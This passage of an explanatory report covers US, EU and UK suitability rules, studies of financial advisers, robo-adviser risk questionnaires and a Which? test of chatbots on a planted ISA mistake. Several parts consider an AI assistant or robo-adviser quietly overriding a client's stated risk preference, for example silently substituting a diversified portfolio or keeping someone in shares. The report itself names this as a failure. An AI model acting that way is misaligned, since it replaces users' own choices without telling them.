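Under the customer-specific duty, the strategy must also suit the particular client. The broker must consider the client's age, finances, goals, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance, among other things. Ben's willingness to take risks supports a risky strategy, but the fact that he would be paying his rent out of the same $30,000 counts heavily against it.

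The quantitative duty covers trades that are acceptable individually but excessive together. FINRA sets no single limit, but it lists signs of excessive trading such as the turnover rate (how many times a year the account's money goes into new purchases) and the cost-equity ratio (a year's costs divided by the money in the account). With five round trips a day, Ben would buy $37.5 million of shares in a year, or 1,250 times his savings. If the $15,000 he loses to the spread counts as a cost, his cost-equity ratio is 50%, so he would have to gain 50% a year to break even. In past cases, regulators have often treated a cost-equity ratio above 20% as a sign of excessive trading.

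Since June 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) stricter Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI) has replaced FINRA's rule for most recommendations to individuals. When making a recommendation, the broker must act in the client's best interest and may not put the firm's interests first. eCFR's *Regulation best interest* keeps FINRA's three duties in a slightly different form and also requires brokers to weigh costs and disclose their conflicts of interest.

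According to the SEC's compliance guide *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), brokers should also consider reasonable alternatives that their firm offers. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* suggests starting this comparison before settling on a recommendation, and looking for other ways to achieve the investor's own objectives. This is close to looking for a matched-risk alternative, but a broker only has to compare what the firm sells. Spending $15,000 on five months of freelancing isn't a financial product, so a broker could comply fully without mentioning it.

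Investment advisers registered with the SEC or a state owe their clients a fiduciary duty. The SEC's staff think this duty generally leads to much the same result as Reg BI when an adviser recommends an investment. The main difference is how long the duty lasts. According to the SEC bulletin, an adviser's duty covers the whole relationship with the client, while a broker's applies only when the broker recommends something. A broker has no duty to monitor Ben's account unless the firm has agreed to. If the firm has agreed and says nothing after a review, its silence counts as a recommendation to hold.

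Both kinds of professional must know enough about a client before recommending anything. According to the bulletin, a firm may need to ask more questions if, for example, a client's stated objectives seem inconsistent. Ben is such a client, because he wants an income as regular as a salary but is willing to lose half his savings. If the firm can't get the information it needs, the staff think it should generally decline to make a recommendation. An assistant can usually do more, because it can give Ben the odds while it waits for his answers.

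### When a correction counts as a recommendation

No precise line separates a recommendation from general information. Under the SEC's guide, the distinction depends on whether an investor could reasonably take a message as a "call to action" and whether it would influence them to trade. The more closely a firm tailors a message to one person, the more likely the message is to count as a recommendation.

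FINRA's suitability rule doesn't cover general explanations of diversification, dollar-cost averaging or the past returns of shares, bonds and cash, as long as the firm doesn't recommend a particular investment alongside them. A broker could therefore explain to Cara how buying in instalments works, or how shares and cash have performed, without first finding out her attitude to risk.

The law treats advising Cara to keep her shares as a separate act from explaining the evidence to her, and only the advice depends on her risk preference. Both FINRA's rule and Reg BI count an explicit recommendation to hold as a recommendation, even though the client doesn't have to do anything. The broker would therefore need good reason to believe that holding those shares suited Cara's finances and risk tolerance. This fits the earlier finding that following the advice to "stay invested" can expose her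 to more risk than her own plan would.

If Ben asks for no recommendation, he gets little protection. IRI's *Overview of Reg BI* (2022), an outline by a trade body for the retirement-income industry, notes that the regulation doesn't cover self-directed or unsolicited trades, even if the broker has separately recommended something else. Nor does the broker have to refuse an order that goes against its own advice. Under Reg BI, a broker could recommend a diversified fund to Ben on Monday and process his day trades on Tuesday without asking how likely he thought he was to succeed.

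### Approving a day-trading account

US regulators make a partial exception for day trading. FINRA's *2130. Approval Procedures for Day-Trading Accounts* applies to firms that promote day trading. Before opening an account for an ordinary customer, such a firm must provide a risk warning and then either approve the customer for day trading or get a written statement that the customer doesn't intend to day trade. The firm can't rely on the statement if it knows the customer does intend to. If it later learns that the customer is day trading, it has at most ten days to complete the approval process.

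To approve Ben, the firm would need reasonable grounds to believe day trading was appropriate for him. It would have to find out his objectives, trading experience, income, net worth, tax position, employment, dependents and age. This list doesn't include risk tolerance, though it isn't exhaustive. Ben would be hard to approve with $30,000 and no salary, however much risk he was willing to take.

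The standard warning, in FINRA's *2270. Day-Trading Risk Disclosure Statement*, describes Ben's situation closely. It tells customers to be prepared to lose everything they trade with and not to use emergency savings or money they need for living expenses. It also refers to evidence that starting with less than $50,000 makes it significantly harder to profit. But it omits the share of day traders who lose money, which is the figure he most needs. Its cost example of 29 trades a day at $16 each, or $111,360 a year, is also out of date because many brokers now charge no commission.

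The warning fits Ben less well where it describes day trading as generally inappropriate for someone with "limited resources and limited investment or trading experience and low risk tolerance." Ben has limited resources but not a low risk tolerance, so he could conclude that the warning was meant for more timid people.

Ben could still start day trading without approval or a warning if he opened an account with a broker that doesn't promote day trading. A firm isn't promoting it just because its website lets customers buy and sell the same shares many times a day. It is promoting it if its advertising praises rapid trading or encourages people to trade like professionals. Astarita, a securities lawyer, warns in *Day Trading Rules* (2000, updated 2026) that firms can't rely entirely on this distinction, because regulators can take into account that many of a firm's customers day trade. Paying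 an outside promoter also counts as promotion.

### The end of the $25,000 minimum

Until 2026, the rule that most small day traders ran into was a minimum balance for margin accounts, in which the broker lends customers part of the price of their investments. Anyone who made four or more day trades within five business days became a "pattern day trader," unless those trades were 6% or less of their total trades. They then had to keep at least $25,000 in the account and couldn't day trade while the balance was lower.

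On April 14, 2026, the SEC approved eliminating this rule. FINRA (2026) announced that the change would take effect on June 4 and that brokers would have until October 20, 2027 to phase it in. Customers therefore have to ask their broker which rules apply to their account.

The change removed the $25,000 minimum, the "pattern day trader" label and a separate formula for how much day traders could borrow. It left in force the approval and warning rules, as Astarita points out, and the ordinary margin requirements. FINRA's *Understanding the New Intraday Margin Requirements* (2026) explains that customers need at least $2,000 in the account to trade with borrowed money. Their own stake must equal at least 25% of the value of the shares they hold, and this now applies throughout the day, not only at the close.

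With $30,000, Ben could hold $120,000 of shares at the 25% minimum, although his broker could set a stricter limit. If he bought $130,000, he would need $32,500 and be $2,500 short. The broker could block the purchase as he made it, or work out the shortfall at the end of the day and ask him to cover it. If he made a practice of paying late and still owed money after five business days, the broker would have to stop him from borrowing more for 90 days or until he paid. Shortfalls of up to $1,000, or 5% of the account if that is less, don't count towards such a practice.

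These limits control borrowing but do little about steady losses. Suppose Ben breaks even on his trades and withdraws $3,000 a month to live on. After two months he has $24,000 left, enough for eight more months. The old rule would have required him to stop day trading in a margin account at that point, but the new one lets him continue until the money is nearly gone. If he never borrows, he may never have a shortfall.

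Commenters disagreed about whether small traders needed this protection. The SEC's approval order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2026), reports that most of them supported the change. Some called the minimum an arbitrary barrier that favored the rich. Others argued that it made trading more dangerous because people held losing shares overnight to avoid making a fourth day trade.

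NASAA, an association of state and other regional securities regulators, objected that commission-free apps and social media promoters were drawing inexperienced people into speculation, and that FINRA hadn't justified removing the old rules altogether. The SEC accepted that new technology doesn't make day trading less risky. But it thought the new margin requirements dealt with the risk of trading on borrowed money and closed a gap by including options bought on the day they expire.

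FINRA also argued that one of the main reasons for the old rule had largely disappeared, since commissions no longer eat up the returns of people who trade too much. This is only partly convincing, because Ben's spread costs would be $15,000 a year even if he paid no commission.

The old $25,000 minimum was a crude test of a trader's capacity to bear losses. It stopped some people who understood the odds and wanted to take the risk, but let anyone with enough money trade on a false belief. Removing it leaves more of the choice to traders without giving them better information.

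### Europe: advise, warn or carry out the order

Article 25 of MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, sets three levels of checking, depending on which service the client uses.

If a firm gives Ben personal advice, it must carry out a full suitability assessment, which includes asking about his knowledge and experience, his financial situation, including his ability to bear losses, and his objectives, including his risk tolerance. A more detailed regulation from 2017 forbids the firm from recommending anything if none of its products or services is suitable. An adviser who had only trading strategies to offer would therefore be unable to recommend any of them to Ben.

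If he wants to trade a complex product, such as a contract for difference, without advice, the firm carries out a narrower appropriateness test to assess whether he has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks. It doesn't have to ask whether he can afford to lose the money or wants to take the risk. If he lacks the knowledge or experience, the firm must warn him, but he can then go ahead. The firm must also warn him if he refuses to answer.

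This test comes closest to checking risk perception, but it can still miss Ben's mistake. He might correctly explain what leverage does and how quickly a contract can lose money without knowing how often people like him make a profit, so he could still believe he has a 95% chance of avoiding a large loss.

Firms can skip even this test for simple products, such as ordinary shares listed on a stock exchange. This is called execution-only dealing. The client has to start the transaction, and the firm must tell them that it isn't assessing whether the product is appropriate. The firm generally can't skip the test if it is lending the client money to buy the shares.

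European firms therefore have to do the fewest checks on Ben's original plan, which was to trade ordinary shares with his own savings. The law classifies ordinary shares as a simple product, but the danger in his plan comes from trading them five times a day and living on the results, which the classification doesn't take into account.

### Britain: the insistent client

Britain kept most of these rules after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has also written guidance on "insistent clients" in section 9.5A of its conduct rulebook, COBS. An insistent client has received a personal recommendation from a firm, has decided on a different transaction, and wants the same firm to arrange it.

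Suppose an adviser in Leeds recommends that Ben keep his savings in a mix of shares and bonds, and Ben asks the adviser to put $15,000 into three companies instead. If the firm agrees, it should tell him clearly that it didn't recommend this, why it didn't, and what the risks are. It should then get him to acknowledge, in his own words where possible, that he is going against the advice and that the transaction is his own request.

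The procedure separates correction from choice, so the adviser can help Ben without pretending to agree with him or making him give in first. Asking Ben for his own words also helps the adviser find out what he believes. If he writes, "I know I could lose most of this and I want the chance anyway," he has described a preference, whereas "I know these three will double by summer" is a belief the adviser can discuss with him.

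But the acknowledgment also protects the firm if Ben later complains, and he can sign it without understanding the warning. The firm can also refuse to accept him as an insistent client, as many advisers prefer to do. Ben would then probably go to an execution-only broker, where nobody would explain the risks of his plan.

Since 2023, Britain's Consumer Duty has required firms to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm and to support them in pursuing their financial objectives. These requirements are compatible for most customers, but they conflict in Ben's case because helping him pursue his objective may cause that harm.

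Targeted support is a newer service for people who don't pay for full advice. It lets firms suggest a product or course of action designed for a group of customers with similar characteristics, such as people who keep far more in cash than they need for emergencies. The FCA published near-final rules in December 2025 and set April 6, 2026 as the start date. The service should reach people who would otherwise get no suggestion, but it suits Ben poorly. He differs from other people with $30,000 because he wants to leave his job and will take a large risk to do it, and a suggestion designed for the whole group would not account for that.

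### Willing to lose more than he can afford

Ben is willing to lose $15,000, but his finances suggest a much lower limit. The rules on advice require a recommendation to fit both his risk tolerance and his ability to bear losses, a requirement that is explicit in MiFID II. In practice, the lower of the two limits how much risk a firm can recommend. Likewise, a firm can't recommend a volatile portfolio to a rich client who hates losses on the ground that the client could easily afford them.

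American rules contain no such formula. FINRA allows the importance of each part of a client's profile to vary with the circumstances. But its suitability rule separately forbids brokers to recommend a strategy unless they reasonably believe the client has the financial ability to meet the commitment, even if the client is willing to take the risk.

The table shows what a firm has to check in each situation, and whether Ben can go ahead if the result is unfavorable.

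| Situation | Knowledge and experience | Willingness | Capacity | Can Ben go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A US broker or adviser makes a recommendation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by placing his own orders |
| He places an unprompted order with a US broker | No | No | No | Yes |
| A US firm that promotes day trading considers approving him | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Not there, but he can try another broker |
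| An EU firm gives him advice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by placing his own orders |
| An EU firm sells him a complex product without advice | Yes | No | No | Yes, after a warning |
| An EU firm deals in ordinary shares on his instructions | No | No | No | Yes |
| A UK firm treats him as an insistent client | Yes, for its advice | Yes, for its advice | Yes, for its advice | Yes, after a warning, if the firm agrees |

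When a firm advises Ben, his willingness to take risk limits what it may recommend, but he remains free to act against its advice. An adviser who refuses to recommend a $15,000 gamble hasn't changed Ben's preference, because Ben can still place the bet. But an adviser who recommends something safer and lets Ben think it reflects his own attitude to risk is quietly overriding that attitude. The adviser can avoid this by telling Ben that the plan carries less risk than he wanted, and that his rent is the reason.

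None of the rules in the table requires a firm to ask Ben what he thinks his chances are. Advisers record how much risk a client wants and how much experience they have, but a client can answer both questions honestly and still be badly wrong about the odds.

### Why Ana gets the least help

Ana's question about which debt to pay off first falls largely outside these rules, because a credit card balance and a personal loan aren't investments. A broker who told her to clear the loan first would be giving bad advice but wouldn't be recommending a securities transaction.

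Her debts do matter if she asks about investing. SEC staff list debts among the information a firm should generally collect about a client. If Ana asked a broker which fund to buy with her spare $300 a month, the broker would have to compare an uncertain return of perhaps 7% with the certain 24% she would save by paying down the card. Reg BI would also apply if a broker advised her to sell shares to clear the card, since the sale is a securities transaction. An adviser who had agreed to manage her finances as a whole would struggle to justify ignoring her debts, because the fiduciary duty covers so much of the relationship.

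Britain regulates advice on debt separately. Advising a borrower on how to clear a debt under a credit agreement is a regulated activity called debt counselling, and firms that do it must consider the customer's best interests and individual circumstances. These rules could cover a reply to Ana, but they aren't a suitability test and don't address her attitude to risk.

Investment law therefore hardly covers the plan that an adviser could most confidently correct. The rules developed to stop firms from selling people unsuitable investments, and advisers earn no commission for telling Ana to pay her card first.

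### Do advisers correct their clients?

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) studied what advisers do in practice by sending trained auditors, posing as ordinary clients, to advisers in the Boston area. Some auditors presented portfolios built by chasing recent returns, which would give an adviser a reason to trade more. Others presented portfolios with a lot of shares in the client's employer, or a diversified set of cheap index funds, which would earn the adviser little.

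The advisers generally failed to correct their clients' mistakes, and often encouraged those that were good for business. They supported chasing past returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the auditor already had a well-diversified, low-cost portfolio that needed no correction.

The study covers only first meetings with new clients in one city, and it predates Reg BI by several years, so it can't show how American advisers behave now. It does show that a professional's disagreement with a client isn't good evidence that the client is wrong. Someone in Cara's position, with a bad reason for selling, could have seen an adviser, moved to a more expensive fund and still held the same belief.

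Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017), in *Retail Financial Advice*, used records of Canadian advisers and their clients to examine whether advice reflects the client's preferences. The clients' risk tolerance, age, investment horizon, financial knowledge and other characteristics together explained only about 12% of the differences in the proportion of their money held in shares. Adding the identity of the adviser raised this to about 30%. Two clients with similar characteristics could end up with quite different portfolios because they had different advisers.

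The adviser mattered even when the researchers compared the same client's portfolio under different advisers, which suggests that the pattern doesn't arise only because clients pick advisers who think as they do. An adviser's own portfolio was the best predictor of what they would recommend. Clients paid about 2.5% a year in total for these portfolios, roughly 1.5 percentage points more than for a fund that adjusts its mix automatically as the investor ages.

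This looks like an unstated override of the clients' risk tolerance, although the advisers may not have realized they were doing it. They had a record of each client's tolerance but seem to have given it less weight than their own view of a sensible portfolio.

Commissions could explain some of what both studies found, but perhaps not all of it. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021), Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero found that Canadian advisers made the same mistakes with their own money. They traded often, chased returns and bought expensive funds, and kept doing so after they left the industry. Banning commissions wouldn't fix this, because an adviser who sincerely believes that past winners keep winning has no reason to correct a client who believes it too.

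### Correct the reasoning, adapt to the feeling

Advisers have a textbook rule for deciding which of a client's mistakes to correct. Pompian (2012), in *Behavioral Finance and Wealth Management*, divides investors' biases into cognitive ones, which come from faulty reasoning or memory, and emotional ones, which come from feelings and impulses. The adviser should try to correct cognitive biases, since information can often fix them. Emotional biases are harder to correct by argument, so the adviser should usually adapt the portfolio to them.

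Pompian also says the adviser should push harder to correct a bias that could threaten the client's standard of living, and can give way more easily if the client has plenty of money. A poor client with a cognitive bias should therefore get the most correction, and a rich client with an emotional bias should get the most accommodation. For clients in between, the adviser looks for a compromise.

The rule makes some sense. If Cara knows that a steady mix has a lower expected return than holding only shares, but can't sleep during a crash, the adviser should build her a portfolio she can tolerate. If she thinks that shares always fall after a record high, the adviser should show her the figures. The part about wealth resembles how the law treats capacity, and would lead an adviser to be firmer with Ben than with someone who had $3 million.

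The rule's weakness is that the source of a belief doesn't determine whether the belief is wrong. Pompian lists overconfidence among the emotional biases. If Ben puts his chance of losing half his savings at one in twenty because he enjoys thinking of himself as a natural trader, his belief has an emotional source, and an adviser following the rule would adapt to it. But his estimate is still wrong, and the adviser should correct it.

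Advisers can also make the opposite error. A client might choose a cautious portfolio because they misunderstand probability, and still want it after the misunderstanding is corrected. An adviser who treated the caution itself as a cognitive bias would be correcting a preference that was not mistaken.

The two kinds of bias are often hard to tell apart. Cara's feeling that the market is too high may be a forecast, a fear, or a forecast driven by fear. An adviser who had to classify it before replying would be guessing. It is easier to ask her what she expects to happen and how she would feel if it did. The adviser can check the first answer against the evidence and build the portfolio around the second.

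## How robo-advisers measure risk preference and respond to disagreement

A human adviser who can't tell whether Cara is predicting a crash or dreading one can ask her, but a robo-adviser usually has to rely on an online questionnaire. Robo-advisers are regulated services that use fixed rules to turn a client's answers into a portfolio, which they then manage. In the US they are typically registered investment advisers, so they owe clients the same fiduciary duty as human advisers. But they have to decide in advance how a client's answers about risk determine the amount invested in shares, and what happens if the client disagrees with the result.

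### From questionnaire to portfolio

Wealthfront, one of the first American robo-advisers, publishes its method (Wealthfront, 2024). It starts with broad types of investment, such as US shares, foreign shares and government bonds, and picks a cheap index fund for each. Software then combines these funds into 20 model portfolios, from very low to fairly high risk, each with the highest expected return, after fees and tax, for its level of volatility.

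Wealthfront uses a questionnaire to decide which of its 20 portfolios to recommend. The questionnaire has only a few questions, while Wealthfront says many advisers ask about 25. Some are about the client's willingness to take risk. Others are about capacity, which Wealthfront judges by whether the client will probably have enough money at retirement to cover their spending. Wealthfront uses the answers to give the client a risk score from 0.5 to 10, in half-point steps, and each score has its own portfolio.

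Wealthfront averages its scores for willingness and capacity to take risk, giving more weight to the lower score, whereas a firm could use the lower score alone. Wealthfront doesn't state the exact weights, so the table uses assumed weights of 70% for the lower score and 30% for the higher.

| Client | Willingness | Capacity | Simple average | Weighted average | Lower number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
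| Ben | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 4 | 2 |
| A wealthy client who hates losses | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 4 | 2 |

Under the weighted average, Ben's portfolio is much safer than he asked for but still riskier than his finances support. The wealthy client's portfolio is riskier than she wants because she can afford the risk. This happens with any weights, as long as the higher number has some weight. Using the lower number avoids both problems and fits better with suitability law. Wealthfront lets her reduce the score afterwards, but she would first have to notice that it was higher than her answers implied.

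The capacity questions could also miss Ben's main problem, because they are about retirement and he may be unable to pay his rent next year. If he fills in the form before resigning, he will truthfully report a salary he is about to lose.

Wealthfront leans towards caution because it believes people consistently overstate their tolerance for risk. It also cites DALBAR's estimate that the average stock fund investor trailed the S&P 500 index by 2.14 points a year over 30 years through bad timing. Gaps like this can have other causes, as the dispute over Morningstar's figures showed, so they are weak evidence that people misjudge their tolerance. Even if most clients overstate it, those who answer accurately will get less risk than they asked for.

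Once the client has a portfolio, the robo-adviser rebalances it to keep the proportions near their targets. Suppose Cara has $10,000 in a portfolio of 75% shares and 25% bonds. If shares gain 30% and bonds gain 4%, she has $9,750 in shares and $2,600 in bonds. Shares are now 79% of the total, so the robo-adviser moves about $490 from shares to bonds to restore the split. If shares instead lose 25% while bonds still gain 4%, shares fall to 68% of the total, and the robo-adviser buys about $540 more of them.

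Rebalancing by buying shares after a fall may alarm someone who dreads crashes, but it keeps her risk at the level she chose. In 2017, the SEC's staff suggested that robo-advisers tell clients beforehand that an algorithm might rebalance without regard to market conditions. *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), a collection of documents on digital advice from the law firm Morgan Lewis, reprints the guidance.

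### What a risk question measures

Most robo-advisers choose portfolios by weighing the expected return against the variance. In its simplest form, the calculation gives each portfolio a value:

value = expected return − (γ / 2) × variance

γ (gamma) is the client's risk aversion. If the only choice is between shares and cash, Merton's formula in the section on market timing shows which proportion of shares gives the highest value.

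A firm could estimate γ by asking a client about a simple gamble, such as the fund from the first section, which has even chances of gaining 30% or losing 10%. Its expected return is 10% and its variance is 0.2², or 0.04. Suppose the client likes the fund as much as a savings account that pays a guaranteed 4%. Then 0.10 − (γ / 2) × 0.04 = 0.04, so γ is 3. If shares return 7% with a volatility of 16% and cash pays 3%, this client should hold 52% in shares.

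If she had said 5% instead of 4%, γ would be 2.5 and she should hold 62.5% in shares. If she had said 3%, she should hold about 45%. Few people know their own preferences this precisely, so a small slip in answering could move thousands of dollars.

*FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a nationwide survey of experienced US investors. The order of the answer choices significantly affected their responses to risk questions that robo-advisers commonly use. Two clients with the same attitude to risk could therefore get different portfolios if one firm lists the cautious answer first and another lists it last.

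Many questionnaires also ask what the client would do if the market fell. Cara might answer that she would sell, either because she can't stand losing money or because she believes that falling prices keep falling. The first reason is a risk preference and the second is a belief about the market, but the form records the same answer for both. Asking about a gamble with stated odds reduces this problem because it leaves less room for her own forecast. But a gamble is less like the decision she will face, and she may not know how she would behave with real money.

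Firms have no common standard for turning clients' answers into portfolios. Ross (2019), in *To Advise, or Not to Advise*, summarizes research on how robo-advisers assess clients and describes their methods and output as sometimes simplistic. Robo-advisers ask fewer questions on average than human advisers.

Robo-advisers can recommend very different portfolios for the same person. FINRA's 2016 report on digital advice cites a comparison by the research firm Cerulli Associates, in which seven digital services recommended portfolios for an imaginary 27-year-old saving for retirement. The proportion in shares ranged from 51% to 90%. If shares lost 25% and everything else gained 3%, the portfolio with 51% in shares would lose about 11%, and the one with 90% would lose about 22%.

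Firms can agree about a client's attitude to risk and still recommend very different portfolios because they disagree about the market. In the formula above, someone with a γ of 3 should hold 52% in shares if the firm expects shares to beat cash by 4 points a year, but 91% if it expects 7 points. The range therefore doesn't prove that any of the services misread the client. The client would have trouble telling whether a firm had misread them or simply held a different view of the market, since the firm presents the result as a portfolio that matches their tolerance for risk.

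A client's answers can also conflict. If one answer shows a high willingness to take risk and another shows a low one, Wealthfront sets the score below the average of the two. This is a cautious way to handle confusion, but the client may not be confused. Ben, for example, could reasonably be bold with his savings but cautious about his rent, and lowering his score would hide that difference.

The SEC staff's guidance suggests pointing out the apparent contradiction and letting the client reconsider, or flagging the answers for someone at the firm to follow up. FINRA's list of effective practices also includes addressing contradictory answers and assessing both willingness and capacity to take risk. Asking Ben takes more effort than lowering his risk score, but it could reveal that he has two goals that need to be treated separately.

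### How often to ask again

A client's attitude to risk can change after a divorce, an inheritance or a new job, so a robo-adviser that asks only once will eventually work from an old answer. But if it asks constantly, it may pick up passing moods. Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, modelled this trade-off mathematically.

In their model, the client's true risk aversion depends on age, personal circumstances and the state of the economy. When the robo-adviser asks about it, the client's answer also reflects how the market has done lately:

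reported γ = true γ × e^(−β × x)

Here *x* is the average amount per month by which the market has beaten expectations since the last contact, and β measures how strongly the client's mood follows the market. Suppose Cara's β is 4 and the market returned 5 percentage points less than expected over the past month. She reports a γ about 22% higher than her true one. If 75% in shares suits her true attitude, the robo-adviser will move her to 61%. If the market had instead returned 5 points more than expected, the robo-adviser would move her to 92%.

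If the robo-adviser asks only every four months, and the other three months go as expected, the average shortfall is 1.25 points a month. Her answer would then be about 5% too high, putting her at 71%. Good and bad months partly cancel out over longer periods, so asking less often makes the answers less distorted by mood.

The drawback is that the robo-adviser doesn't hear about changes in her life between contacts. In one of the paper's examples, there is a 5% chance each month of a personal change that alters the client's risk aversion, often by enough to halve it or raise it by half. Capponi and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the average error in the robo-adviser's estimate of risk tolerance, which they define as 1/γ:

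error ≈ √(2/π) × [(1 − k) × m/√φ + k × √(m²/φ + c²)]

- φ is the number of months between contacts.
- m is β times the market's monthly volatility, and measures the effect of mood.
- c is the typical size of a personal change, here 0.64.
- k is (φ − 1)/2 times the monthly chance of such a change. It is roughly the chance that the latest answer is out of date.

The first term covers the times when nothing in the client's life has changed and mood is the only source of error. The second covers the times when the client's answer is also out of date. The table uses the paper's example, with annual market volatility of 20%, and a β of 4.

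| Time between contacts | Average error in estimated risk tolerance |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 18% |
| 2 months | 14% |
| 4 months | 12% |
| 6 months | 13% |
| 12 months | 18% |

For this client, asking every month is about as inaccurate as asking once a year, and the best interval is about four months. For someone half as sensitive to the market, the best interval is two or three months. It gets longer when the market is more volatile and shorter when the client's circumstances change more often.

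These results depend on a distinction that is much harder to draw in life than in the model. Capponi and colleagues treat greater caution in a recession as part of the client's true attitude, but greater caution after poor returns as a bias. If Cara lost a quarter of her savings and couldn't sleep, she might be in a passing mood, or she might have learned something lasting about herself. Her capacity for risk would have changed too, because she would have less money. A robo-adviser could wait a few months and ask again, but by then the market may have recovered and she may have forgotten how the loss felt.

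Capponi and colleagues also ask whether the robo-adviser should sometimes go against the client's wishes. They judge portfolios by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above cash divided by the volatility. In their model, shares offer more return for their risk during recessions, when clients want to hold fewer of them, so a client who sells in a recession ends up with a lower Sharpe ratio. They suggest keeping the proportions of shares and cash the same throughout as a reasonable middle course, partly because it is hard to tell when a recession has begun.

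If the model's assumptions hold, this is good evidence about the cost of selling in a recession, but it doesn't show whether the client should accept that cost. A Sharpe ratio measures return per unit of risk, not how much the client minds the risk. If she becomes more cautious in a recession and still wants to sell, knowing that this will probably lower her return, she isn't making the mistake that the ratio measures. A robo-adviser that kept her in shares without telling her would be overriding her attitude to risk.

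### When the client wants a different portfolio

Robo-advisers differ in how much they let clients change their risk tolerance. Wealthfront's *The Right and Wrong Reasons to Change Your Risk Tolerance* (2014) reports that clients ask about changing it most often when sharp market rises or falls make them excited or nervous. This fits the pattern that Capponi and colleagues assume.

They quote an earlier Wealthfront policy that allowed clients to change their score once a month. The firm also encouraged clients who tried to change it more than three times in a year to find another investment manager. Wealthfront's current instructions, *How do I change my risk level for my Automated Investing Account?*, don't mention a monthly limit. The client presses a plus or minus button and then drags a slider marked "Acknowledge and update."

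Wealthfront argues against changing a risk score frequently. Its explainer on risk scores lists large changes in spending, income or net worth as good reasons to change the score, but calls changing it because of market performance a form of market timing that is "unlikely to work." Stash, an investment app, similarly tells clients in *Changing Your Risk Level* to update their risk level only when their finances have changed, and not out of optimism, fear or curiosity.

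This advice corrects Cara's mistake if she lowers her score expecting to raise it again before prices recover. But it fits poorly if she has learned that she permanently wants less risk. In that case she isn't trying to time the market, and her finances may have changed very little. A firm could tell the two cases apart by asking whether she plans to raise the score later.

Some robo-advisers limit which portfolios clients can choose. Revolut lets clients switch only to a portfolio with less risk than the one it recommended, and only once a month (*Change my portfolio and risk level in Robo-Advisor account*). Robinhood says it chooses how clients' money is split so that they take an amount of risk that makes sense for them (*Why can’t I change the way my money is split*).

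Revolut's rule lets a client choose less risk but not more. This is defensible because too much risk can cost someone their rent money, while too little usually means slower growth. But the rule treats a client with little capacity for loss the same as one who can afford large losses and scored low only because they misunderstood a question.

Under the SEC staff's guidance, if a client picks a portfolio that doesn't match their answers, the firm should consider explaining why another would suit them better, for example in a pop-up box. The client can still go ahead with their choice. This resembles the British procedure for insistent clients, except that the firm can't use a pop-up box to ask why the client disagrees.

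Taxes can also slow a change. According to Wealthfront's *What happens when you change the allocation or risk score*, the firm tries to limit the tax bill when it moves a taxable account to a new mix. If the client has large untaxed gains, the portfolio may differ from its target for a long time. Cara could lower her score and still own most of her old shares. To decide whether the delay is worth it, she would need to know how much tax it saves and how much extra risk she carries meanwhile.

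### A menu without day trading

These services offer only diversified portfolios, so none of them has to write Ben a day-trading plan. In its recommended portfolios, Wealthfront doesn't borrow to invest, holds at most 45% in US shares and limits most other types of investment to 35%. Clients can customize their portfolios, but only with funds from its selection. Even someone who wants as much risk as possible can't use the service to put $15,000 into one company or trade five times a day.

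The menu therefore prevents the worst consequences of Ben's belief about strategy without anyone needing to discuss it. Wealthfront argues with clients about market timing because they can use the risk score to try it, but it has no similar reason to ask Ben how many day traders make a living.

This works as long as Ben is willing to choose from the portfolios the service offers. Suppose he fills in the form and the service offers him its riskiest portfolio. Like the index fund, it would earn far too little for him to live on. He would probably conclude that the service wasn't for him and open an account with an ordinary broker, still believing that day trading could replace his salary.

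The menu also restricts clients whose risk preferences involve no mistake. Someone who knows the odds and wants to bet on a long shot gets the same riskiest portfolio as someone who merely likes shares. This is acceptable in a service that openly sells diversified portfolios, because clients can see what it offers and keep some of their money elsewhere.

If a robo-adviser's form doesn't ask about debts, it could invest Ana's spare $300 a month in a sensible portfolio while her credit card charges 24% interest, and she might not notice the omission. The SEC staff warn robo-advisers not to imply that they provide a comprehensive financial plan if they don't consider a client's debts.

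A general AI assistant has no such menu, so Ben can ask it for a trading schedule and Cara can ask it for dates to sell and buy back. If it gave either of them a diversified portfolio without explanation, it would be restricting their choices as a robo-adviser does, but without the openness that makes the restriction acceptable. It has to address the belief behind the request directly or help with a plan that rests on it. Unlike most questionnaires, it can also ask why two answers conflict or whether an answer about selling expresses a fear or a forecast.

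An assistant that remembers past conversations also has to balance stale answers against passing moods. A robo-adviser can choose when to ask about risk, but users decide when to write to an assistant, and they may write about their investments mainly when the market has moved sharply. If Cara writes "I can't take any more losses" during a crash and the assistant stores this as her permanent attitude to risk, it could recommend overly cautious plans for years. It would do better to store the remark with the date and the state of the market, and to ask her again in a calmer month before relying on it.

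## Whether AI assistants correct mistaken money plans

An AI assistant can fail Ben by writing his trading plan without noticing the mistaken belief behind it, or by noticing the belief and then recommending something that doesn't suit his finances or his attitude to risk. Evidence on the first failure comes from tests in which the consumer group Which? planted mistakes in questions to see whether chatbots would catch them. Evidence on the second comes from academic studies that measured which facts about a client change the portfolio a model recommends.

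### A tax allowance that was £5,000 too high

In September 2025, Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools. Each subject included a question with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording. The flawed money question was how to invest "my £25k annual ISA allowance." An ISA is a British account in which savings and investments grow tax-free, and a person could pay in at most £20,000 a year.

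Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice on investing the full £25,000, which could have led someone to break the tax rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure. Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000.

Those last two replies are good means-end corrections. The user wants to invest £25,000, an ISA can take only £20,000 of it, and the assistant suggests where to put the rest. It doesn't need to know the user's attitude to risk, because the limit is the same for everyone.

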